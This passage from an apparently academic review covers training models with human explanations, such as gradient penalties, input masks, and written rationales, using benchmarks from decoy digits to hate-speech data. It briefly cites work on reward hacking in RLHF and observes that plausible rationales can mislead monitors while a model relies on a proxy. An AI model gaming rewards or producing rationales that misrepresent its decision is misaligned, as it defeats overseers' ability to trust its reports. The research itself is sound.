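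$$\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity of that order. To make the change small, $\alpha/\beta$ has to be small, which means very long length scales and so very smooth functions. Smoothing a neural network usually means penalising all its weights, and this flattens its response to the relevant elements as well.

The proof relies on approximations, including that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Heo and colleagues derive a similar estimate, which grows with the squared weights and with the distance moved. They also checked the claim on the points in a plane described earlier, where the curved boundary between the training points became straight only when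 they added a strong penalty on the weights.

### Training on changed inputs

If the trouble is that the network can change its answer between the training points, an obvious remedy is to train it there as well. Heo and colleagues alter the irrelevant elements of each example and require the network to keep predicting the same label. With $m$ as the mask (1 again means irrelevant), $\ell$ as the label loss and $\gamma$ as a weight, the loss for one example is

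$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\gamma\max_{|\varepsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\varepsilon\odot m),\,y\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-wise multiplication, so only irrelevant elements change, each by at most $\kappa$. This detects the staircase because brightening a grey square by 25 levels turns the shade for a 3 into the shade for a 2, and a network that reads the shade then gets the label wrong.

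Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes. The simplest averages the loss over random noise. The second searches for a damaging change by following the gradient of the loss uphill for a few steps. The third feeds a range of values for each irrelevant element through the network, calculates a range that must contain every possible output, and trains against the worst value in that range. The third method gives a guarantee but works poorly in large networks.

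A second theorem bounds the remaining dependence on the irrelevant direction by a multiple of $C\alpha/\beta$. Here $C$ is the largest distance, along that direction, between any input and the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. Better coverage reduces $C$, so the bound can shrink without extra smoothing.

If a model depends only on the relevant elements, however, the changes don't affect its output, and the second term of the loss repeats the first. Training on changed inputs constrains the model between the training points, but it is no better than a gradient penalty at distinguishing a proxy from the intended concept.

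It has a weakness of its own when there are many irrelevant elements. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$, and one relevant feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features. The weight on the relevant feature is then

$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{K+D}.$$

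When $K=10$, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with 10, 0.09 with 100, and about 0.025 with 392 (half the pixels of an MNIST image). The model averages the irrelevant features, which largely cancels out the noise that training added to them.

A gradient penalty has a milder form of this problem. In a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the irrelevant features has the same average effect as adding $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$ to the loss, which is a gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over $D$ features, the sum of squared weights is only $1/D$, but a larger $\sigma^2$ compensates. At a strength of 1,000, the relevant feature in the example with 392 irrelevant ones would get a weight of 0.96. In a deep network, however, such a strong penalty may also make the output insensitive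 to everything else.

### What happened on the benchmarks

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on a harder version of the decoy digits, where one half of each image is a coloured decoy and the two halves randomly swap places. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, with the background marked as irrelevant, and photographs of skin lesions. A coloured patch appeared next to half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any group of images, averaged over three runs.

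| | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for damaging changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Guaranteed range | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Guaranteed range and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

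The gradient penalty's score on the digits may be too high, as none of the alternative settings listed in the same paper scored above 36.2%. Either way, the combined methods did far better. Measurements of the gradients suggest this is because the penalty suppressed the response to the decoy partly by suppressing the response to the whole image. On a typical training image, the gradient on the decoy half had a length of only 0.0023 with the penalty, against 6.7 with the guaranteed range. Relative to the gradient on the digit half, however, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the guaranteed range.

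The penalty similarly lowered average accuracy on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining it with the search for damaging changes gave 94.6% accuracy and less reliance on the irrelevant regions. On the skin lesions, the combination took seven times as long to train as a network with labels alone, while the penalty by itself took 2.3 times as long.

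The skin lesions are the most instructive case for a missing concept. Among lesions without a patch, a network trained on labels alone correctly classified 55.9% of the harmless ones and 79.6% of the cancerous ones. With the gradient penalty, the figures were 67.1% and 63.2%, so the average of the two fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. Even the best combined method had an average of only 70.0%, and results varied by several points between runs. Much of the gain in the worst group may therefore have come from classifying fewer lesions without a patch as cancerous. There is little sign that the networks became better at recognising cancer. They were small and were not pretrained on other images, so they may not have been able to learn what a dermatologist looks for. Heo and colleagues also note that the masks cover only the patch and leave other spurious features unmarked.

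The networks still used the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over it with its average colour, accuracy on lesions with a patch fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the search method and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the guaranteed range. Both lower figures varied by about 17 points between runs. A network's predictions can be stable under small changes to a patch's pixels and still change when the patch is removed.

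### Other ways to measure importance

The penalty can use another estimate of what a network relies on instead of the gradient. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contributions of a chosen group of features and of the rest. This method can penalise interactions between features as well as the features themselves. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes the resulting loss as a label loss plus an explanation error, with target scores from a person's prior knowledge. A person could use such a target to specify that two words should not count in combination, which a mask over single words can't express. But the target can't give the network a way to compute the right combination.

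*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival method, criticizes contextual decomposition for scoring groups of features rather than each feature and for needing special rules for each type of layer. In tests by Heo and colleagues, contextual decomposition scored 10.0% on the worst group of decoy digits, no better than training on labels alone. They attribute the gap from the original results partly to the harder digits and, for the lesions, to different measures and the lack of a pretrained network.

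Shao and colleagues (2021) proposed a penalty based on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. Heo and colleagues left this penalty out of their comparison because its code was not public. Influence estimates may be unreliable in deep networks. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found that an example's influence fades as training continues, which limits how well the estimates predict the result of retraining without that example. They did not test the penalty by Shao and colleagues.

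Ross and colleagues avoided requiring a response inside the highlight, but some losses do require one. For questions about images, Selvaraju and colleagues (2019) penalise a network if it ranks the regions of a picture by importance differently from people. This rules out the constant model, which a gradient penalty allows, but it doesn't rule out proxies. Suppose a bag-of-words model of the match reports has to respond to every word of "Reds easily beat Blues". It can give "Reds", "beat" and "Blues" weights of 1, 1 and −2. All three words occur in every report, so these weights always add up to zero, and "easily" still determines the answer. A gradient-based attribution map would highlight the whole clause, just as the annotator did.

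Tao and Shokri avoid attribution maps by matching internal features. Their training alternates between fitting the whole network to the labels and adjusting a single inserted layer that does the matching. In one experiment, they trained networks to distinguish drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 1,000 training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 84.6%, those trained with the gradient penalty 82.2% and those trained with their method 91.6%. But the matching target comes from the network's own layers, so if those layers don't encode the intended concept, the features of the highlighted part won't contain it either.

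*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trains RoBERTa, a text model, to bring its attributions closer to human rationales, but warns that closer agreement doesn't guarantee that the attributions reflect how the model decides. Two attribution methods ranked the paper's models in the same order but gave them different absolute scores.

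### Large models

Several recent methods for large models pursue the same aim without penalising input gradients. One obstacle to such penalties is that a language model receives each token as a long vector whose components mean little individually, a difficulty Ross and colleagues had noted for word vectors. For models that match images with text, *StarFT* (2025) adds spurious words to the captions and keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs for these captions close to the original model's, so that fine-tuning doesn't create new shortcuts.

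Two papers use gradients with respect to a model's parameters rather than its input, and neither uses an input mask. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses these gradients to find training examples that seem to encourage shortcuts and gives those examples less weight. One warning sign is a gradient that comes mostly from the answer tokens and little from the reasoning before them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the parameter gradient, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

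*DeShortcut-Align* is the method most similar to training on changed inputs. It trains reasoning models to respond consistently when the formatting around a request changes, so the formatting is the irrelevant part of the input. But a trigger word inside the request stays the same in every format, so consistency alone can't stop a model from refusing because of that word. The method therefore adds contrasting examples for such words.

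## When the right and the wrong feature lie in the same place

ColorMNIST puts the shortcut on the digit itself, whereas the grey squares in Decoy MNIST sat in the corners, where a mask could cover them without touching the digit. Each of the ten digits has its own colour in the training images, and the pairing changes in the test images. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a small image network that got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images. It classified one zero as a nine because it was in the colour that nines had in training. The attribution map marks the strokes of the zero, which a person would also mark. But the network was using the colour of those strokes instead of their shape, so highlighting the digit would not have corrected it.

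Marking colour channels instead of whole pixels doesn't solve the problem. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. If the digit has the colour $(c_R,c_G,c_B)$ and a brightness of $s_i$ at pixel $i$, these numbers are

$$(s_i c_R,\; s_i c_G,\; s_i c_B).$$

Every number in the image is the product of a shape value $s_i$ and a colour value from $c$. Marking green and blue as irrelevant leaves $s_i c_R$, which contains the shape but also depends on how red the digit is, and that may be enough to tell many of the ten colours apart. If the input had separate entries for shape and colour, a single mark on the colour would be enough. Stammer and colleagues cite an earlier attempt with a penalty based on contextual decomposition, which reached only 31% on a version of the test with inverted colours.

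### Marking objects and marking attributes

To test feedback on separate attributes, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with up to ten objects, each with a shape, size, material, colour and position. A scene belongs to a class if it contains a certain combination of objects, but in some classes one of these objects has an attribute in every training image that the class doesn't require. The smaller version of the dataset has three classes.

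| Class | Rule | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No extra attribute | No change |

A larger version adds four classes. The first requires a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. The second requires at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. The third requires three metal cylinders in the right half of the image. The fourth requires three spheres in the left half, and a tenth of its images also have three metal cylinders on the right. Each class has 3,000 training images and 750 test images.

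Stammer and colleagues simulated the human feedback from the known contents of each scene. For an ordinary image network, they made masks that marked the objects named in the class rule as relevant (1), and penalised the squared difference between the mask and the network's attribution map. For class 1, the mask covers the large cube and the large cylinder, and therefore also the cube's grey colour.

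They compared this network with an object-based model that works in two stages. A detector first turns the image into a list of objects, each with entries for its position and for every possible shape, size, material and colour. A transformer then classifies the scene from the list. The model's attributions refer to these entries, so the feedback can mark "large" and "cube" as relevant and leave "grey" unmarked. The validation images used for the table have the same extra attributes as the training images.

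| | 3 classes, validation | 3 classes, test | 7 classes, validation | 7 classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, labels alone | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, object masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object-based model, labels alone | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Object-based model, attribute feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

With three classes, the object masks raised the image network's test accuracy by only half a percentage point. The attribution maps shifted to the relevant objects, but the network still made mistakes about them. It had difficulty mainly with the grey cube and little trouble with the metal sphere. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour was the easiest feature to recover from untrained networks.

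With seven classes, the same kind of mask raised accuracy by almost five points. A scene may contain part of another class's rule, though never the whole rule, so a large grey cube can also appear outside class 1. The larger dataset has more such scenes, which makes grey a less reliable sign of class 1. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this is why all the models did better on the three shared classes when trained on seven. It may also be why the masks helped, since the labels now gave evidence against the proxy while the masks directed the network to both relevant objects.

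Feedback on attributes brought larger gains on the three-class set, but the comparison favours the object-based model. Stammer and colleagues had pretrained that model's detector on the original CLEVR scenes with labels for every attribute, so it already had the concepts used in the feedback. The architectures also differ: even without feedback, the object-based model was 11 points ahead of the image network on three classes, and feedback added about 10 more. The attribute feedback also contained the complete class rule, whereas the masks gave only the location of the relevant objects. The experiment shows that feedback can separate colour from shape once a model represents them separately, but not how an image network would acquire that representation.

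The detector also limited the result. When Stammer and colleagues replaced its output with the true list of attributes, the model with feedback reached almost perfect test accuracy.

A concept can be missing from the second stage too. On the seven-class set, feedback brought the model's attributions 54% closer to the correct ones on average, but only 29% closer for the class with the cyan object and for the class with three spheres. Stammer and colleagues explain this by the transformer's weakness at counting objects with a given combination of attributes. If so, marking the right attributes on each object didn't teach the model to count them. The class with three metal cylinders doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also requires counting, yet its attributions came 62% closer.

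Named attributes also allow one correction to apply to every image. Stammer and colleagues trained the object-based model with the rule that grey never matters, by applying the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to the entry for "grey" instead of to pixels. Test accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to 83%. These results varied by several points between runs. The rule may also have been easy to circumvent, because an object with none of the other colours must be grey, and a model could infer this from the entries that the rule did not penalise.

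### X-rays from the wrong hospital

The researchers knew exactly where the misleading attribute was in CLEVR-Hans, but in medical images a shortcut may affect the whole picture, including the highlighted area. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied this with two tasks on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 90% of those without it from NIH. The validation and test images had the opposite pattern. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had often relied on the patient's shoulder.

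The other task was to detect pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In the training set, 90% of the images with pneumonia had one view, while most of those in the validation and test sets had the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the parts of the lungs that showed the disease, and the boxes served as masks.

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

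- *Masked training* shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training and uses normal images for testing.
- *ActDiff* makes the network's internal features $o$ for the full image $x$ similar to those for the image with shuffled surroundings. It adds $\lambda\,\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\|_2$ to the label loss.
- *Adversarial training* adds a second network that tries to tell from these features whether the surroundings were shuffled, and trains the main network to make this impossible.
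- *GradMask* penalises the input gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- The penalty of Ross and colleagues does the same with the summed log probabilities.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A value far below that means the network has learned a correlation that is reversed in the test. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and an equally large, high-valued area of the attribution map, divided by the total area the two cover. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

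| | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

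For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap, but masked training had the highest AUC and didn't improve the overlap. The mismatch between AUC and overlap was clearer for pneumonia. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its attribution maps overlapped with the experts' boxes no better than before. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. When view and disease were uncorrelated in the training data, networks trained on labels alone had the same overlap as GradMask, 0.17, and an AUC of 0.76.

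GradMask's lead in overlap also depends on the method used to compute the map. The table uses input gradients. When Viviano and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured how much the output changed, GradMask's overlap was 0.08, the same as for training on labels alone.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the networks learned features inside the mask that resemble features outside it. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter that responds to a texture in the lungs will also respond to it in the shoulder. The attribution map may then mark the shoulder even if the network learned the filter from the lungs. As with any highlight, the network can also still rely on a misleading feature inside the mask, for example if the view affects the contrast of the lungs.

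Results in the paper's appendix make it less clear how much of the pneumonia gain came from the masks. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller weights for the ActDiff penalty, their search selected a weight of about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was slightly higher, at 0.71. They suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect because the boxes are small. The gain may also have come from this network's learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than that of the network trained on labels alone. They also used validation images with the reversed correlation to decide when to stop training, which would favour a network that had not yet come to rely on the view.

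In a further test, the validation images had the same correlation between view and disease as the training images, and every penalty had a weight of 1. The pneumonia gains mostly disappeared, with the best method reaching an AUC of only 0.43, against 0.37 for labels alone. For enlarged hearts, masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for labels alone. The pneumonia gains therefore seem to have required images without that correlation, at least for choosing the training settings.

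The poor results for Ross and colleagues' penalty are weak evidence against it. In both tasks, the search selected a weight of 0.0001, the smallest available and far below the 1,000 that Ross and colleagues mostly used. Viviano and colleagues also warn that their samples were small (2,696 training images for pneumonia) and that their training and test data differed greatly. They want tests in other settings before anyone concludes that good attribution maps and good generalisation are unrelated. On synthetic images with a misleading box well away from the relevant shapes, attribution maps and generalisation did improve together.

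### A slur and the way someone uses it

In text, a single word can carry both the intended concept and the proxy. A slur may be an attack or a friendly word between members of the group it targets. A person who highlights the slur in a hateful post has judged how the writer used it, but a model trained on that highlight may learn only to detect the word.

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab by searching for words from lists of abusive language. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hate speech or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average between five and six per post. The three most common content words in the highlights for hate speech are two slurs and "moslems", and they occur in 30% of hateful posts. The three most common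 for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts.

Normal posts have no highlights, so annotators could not mark the words around a slur that make it harmless. The same words can also justify different labels. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) excluded the offensive class from its main tests because of a confounding correlation between the offensive and hateful classes and their rationales.

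*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports annotator agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.49 on which words to highlight and 0.42 on the label, so the annotators apparently found it at least as easy to agree on the important words as on the label. In a Portuguese dataset of comments about politicians, however, agreement was higher on the label (0.75) than on the words (0.62).

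To train on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' masks (1 means relevant) and turned the average $m_i$ for each word into a target for the model's attention:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight the target gives to highlighted words than to the rest. If every annotator marks the same 5 words of a 23-word post, each marked word gets a target of 0.09 at $\tau=1$, and each unmarked word gets 0.03. At $\tau=0.2$, the targets are 0.20 and 0.001. In normal posts, every word gets the same target. So the target for a slur changes with the label, but it doesn't indicate what distinguishes a hateful use from a harmless one.

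Mathew and colleagues tested BERT and a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence. They counted both hateful and offensive posts as toxic and measured bias with three AUCs for each of ten target groups. They then averaged the scores across the groups, giving more weight to those on which the model does worst. The row for posts that all mention the group is the most relevant here, because the mention can't help a model tell toxic posts from non-toxic ones.

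| | Recurrent network, labels alone | Recurrent network, highlights | BERT, labels alone | BERT, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| AUC, toxic and normal posts that all mention the group | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| AUC, normal posts that mention it and toxic posts that don't | 0.662 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| AUC, toxic posts that mention it and normal posts that don't | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.757 | 0.763 |
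| Agreement of attention with highlights (F1) | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.411 |

Training on the highlights raised accuracy by 0.8 points for both models, or about 15 of some 1,900 test posts. The bias results are more encouraging. BERT became better at telling toxic from normal posts that mention a group, roughly as one would expect if it had learned more about how people use the words. Mathew and colleagues write that the highlights reduced bias on every measure, but their table shows that the recurrent network did worse on normal posts that mention a group. BERT's attention matched the highlights less closely after training on them, so it's hard to attribute its gain to attention on the right words.

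Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, instead masked the words that name target communities and reported less bias. This can stop a model from treating the mention of a group as a sign of hate. But masking slurs would also remove the word whose use the model has to judge.

More recent work has brought attention much closer to the highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised a single attention head in BERT (one of the sets of attention weights that each layer computes in parallel). As they raised the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 100, the score for its overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the model's F1 score on the labels barely changed. The model also got no better at separating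 toxic from normal posts that mention a group, the distinction that depends most on how a word is used, and its AUC there stayed between 0.711 and 0.722.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe a trade-off with fairness because this AUC is well below the 0.807 that Mathew and colleagues reported for BERT with highlights. But the AUC of Eilertsen's model was already in the lower range without attention supervision, so some other difference in training probably accounts for the gap. The model did well at distinguishing toxic posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't, with an AUC of 0.835.

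Muscato and colleagues retrained this model with randomly sampled words in place of the human highlights. Accuracy on HateXplain fell from 69.6% to 65.9%, which suggests the choice of words matters there, but on the Portuguese comments it was 90.4% either way. The overlap score on HateXplain was slightly higher with the random words (0.557 against 0.539). A score that high would be surprising if the sampled words were unrelated to the human highlights, so this may have been a weak test of whether the content of the highlights mattered.

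Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts with questionable labels, and accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% when these were removed. However, they found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, and the figures imply that those predictions differed from the labels on about nine in ten of them, so removing them would have raised accuracy even if the labels had been right.

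They also describe a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, which the dataset labels as non-offensive. BERT splits the slur into two pieces, and the supervised head gave them attention weights of 0.665 and 0.328, almost all of its attention. The model still classified the post correctly. The supervised head attended to the word that an annotator would highlight in a hateful post, so the evidence that this use was harmless must have reached the output some other way. It may have come through other attention heads or been mixed into the vectors for the slur itself.

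## Fine-tuning on written rationales

Unlike a highlight, a written rationale can express how the writer used a slur, for example "the writer belongs to this group and is greeting a friend". It can also name properties that don't correspond to any one part of the input, such as the order of two names or the absence of an attack. But the name helps only if the model connects it to the property in the input. A language model may use the word "sarcastic" fluently and still fail to tell which of two reviews is sarcastic.

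### Where the rationale goes

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a particular task. A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token can depend on the input and on everything written so far. The position of the rationale therefore affects what the label can depend on. For an input $x$, a label $y$ and a rationale $r$, the two possible orders are

$$\text{label first: } p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y),\qquad \text{rationale first: } p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

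A model that writes the rationale before the label can draw on the rationale when it generates the label. This resembles chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. If the label comes first, the model generates it without a written rationale to draw on.

A model can also learn to produce the label and the rationale as separate tasks. Each example appears twice, once with the label as the target and once with the rationale. The two outputs then share only the model's parameters.

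Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use rationales as inputs instead. For each new input, a retrieval model looks up rationales that people gave for similar training examples, and the classifier reads them along with the input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{e}p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e).$$

The sum runs over the few rationales $e$ that best match the input. The classifier never receives the example's own rationale, because it often reveals the label and would not exist for a new input.

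### The right sentence from the wrong feature

Suppose the annotator of the match reports always writes as the rationale either "Reds come before Blues, so the Reds won" or the same sentence with the team names swapped. Suppose also that the model can write these sentences but, like the bag-of-words model, cannot use word order in a report and instead relies on the word "easily", which gives the right answer 90% of the time.

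If the label comes first, this model does best by giving 90% probability to the label that "easily" suggests. Its average cross-entropy on the label is then $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx0.325$. During training, the model receives the correct label before it predicts the rationale, and the label determines every word of the rationale, so the rationale adds nothing to the loss. If the rationale comes first, only its first word is uncertain. The average cross-entropy on that word is 0.325, and the other seven words and the label add nothing because the first word determines them. The total is 0.325 in both orders, the same as without rationales.

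Every rationale in this example names the intended concept, but training on these rationales does not push the model toward that concept. The average loss over the eight words is only 0.04, which would also mislead anyone monitoring the rationales.

A rationale adds information only if its wording depends on the input in ways that the label and the proxy don't predict. Real rationales vary more than these two sentences, but many follow a pattern. In an e-SNLI example that Hase and Bansal reproduce, the premise describes a baby who wants to play with a guitar, the hypothesis is "A blonde baby", and the rationale is "Not all babies are blonde." The pattern "not all X are Y" goes with the label "neutral", and the hypothesis supplies both X and Y, so a model could write this rationale without reading the premise. If the premise had described the baby as blonde, the rationale would still be true,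 but the label would be "entailment".

Hase and Bansal review several earlier studies that trained models to produce written rationales along with labels, none of which found a gain in accuracy. They call it possibly concerning that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its task performance. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, raises the same concern about recent models, warning that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process.

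An obvious remedy is to make the answer depend on the rationale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) does this for small models that learn from written reasoning. A marker after each training rationale shows whether it is correct or faulty. The model predicts the answer from the question and the rationale together if the rationale is correct, and writes a better rationale if it is faulty.

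This strengthens the link between the rationale and the answer, but a proxy can still determine the rationale. In the match reports, the word "easily" would determine which rationale the model writes, and that rationale would determine the label. Correcting faulty rationales wouldn't expose the problem either. Only two rationales are possible, so once the marker shows that one is wrong, the model can write the other without using the report.

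### Learning what an explanation refers to

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each input is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The first number in the sequence, the index, determines two pairs of numbers. The second, the indicator, is 1 or 2 and selects which pair to compare. For example, the index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the indicator is 1, the label is 1 when the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

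The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices, so each index appeared only ten times. RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and above 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87%, so the explanations improved accuracy more than the extra labels did.

RoBERTa can compare counts, as the explanation required, but it lacked the information about what to count. The explanation supplied this information, and the 5,000 labels let the model learn to use it. RoBERTa could also combine partial explanations. When each one gave only half of the numbers, accuracy still reached 98% if the retriever always found the relevant explanations.

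The results were much worse when Hase and Bansal used explanations to separate a cause from a correlate. They made the two pairs agree in every training sequence, so that whenever 80s outnumbered 40s, 17s also outnumbered 27s. In the test sequences, the pairs agreed only half the time. Even with a retriever that always found the right explanation, accuracy was around 75%. A model that predicts 1 whenever either pair points to 1 would get this score, because it is right whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they don't. The two features were equally easy to extract, so availability does not explain the failure. Every training label fitted both pairs, so the model had no way to learn what the indicator meant.

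Hase and Bansal also tried explanations that listed only the two numbers to count. A person would probably find these clearer, but accuracy stayed around 75% even when the pairs were uncorrelated in training. In the input, the explanation was two more numbers at the end of a row of numbers, with little to mark them as an instruction. The researchers warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author does.

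From these and further experiments they derive six conditions for learning from retrieved explanations:

1. The model can infer something useful from the input and the explanation together that it can't infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links explanations to new inputs. Without the index in the sequence, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others. When the test used new indices, retrieval beat the baseline by 7.6 points if similar indices stood for similar numbers, and by 4.3 points if they didn't.
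4. The classifier knows how to interpret the explanations or can work it out from the training data.
5. The classifier is already reasonably good before training of the retriever begins.
6. The retriever is already reasonably good before training of the classifier begins.

The fourth condition matters most when the model lacks the concept. It may fail even though the first looks satisfied to the annotator, who knows what the explanation means.

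On three existing datasets, retrieved explanations brought no statistically significant gain with any amount of training data. In SemEval and TACRED, the task is to identify the relation between two marked phrases in a sentence. The table gives the results for the full training sets.

| | Training examples | Explanations | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
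| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.3% | 88.6% |

By comparison, doubling the number of TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of their conditions fails on these datasets but can't tell which. Two of the datasets had few explanations, and many described something a model could easily learn from labels. For example, one TACRED explanation for the label "spouse" is that "'s husband" occurs between the two names and at most five words separate them, which RoBERTa could probably have learned without the explanation.

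### Planted cues

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reported a more favourable result by testing robustness instead of ordinary accuracy. In its training sets, an irrelevant property of the text predicted the label, and the test data lacked that cue. For the match reports, this would mean training only on wins that mention celebrations and defeats that don't.

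They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to give either the label alone or the label with a written explanation. Explanations reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the cues on all four tasks: by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, 9.1 on common-sense claims, 6.5 on posts that might be offensive, and 1.2 on pairs of sentences in which one makes no sense. Explanations written by a model also worked, so the benefit is less likely to have depended on anything particular to human reasons.

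Gradient starvation suggests a possible mechanism, though accuracy alone can't confirm it. The model soon learns to predict the labels from a planted cue, but the cue doesn't help it predict how an explanation continues after the label is known. The model keeps making errors on the explanation's words, and it can reduce them only by learning about the content of the text.

If this account is right, explanations should help mainly against cues unrelated to what they discuss, much as a highlight removes shortcuts outside it. They should help less against a proxy within the content they discuss. For example, in e-SNLI, the word "friends" predicts "neutral" and also appears in the explanation, so a model that relies on the word gets the label and much of the explanation right.

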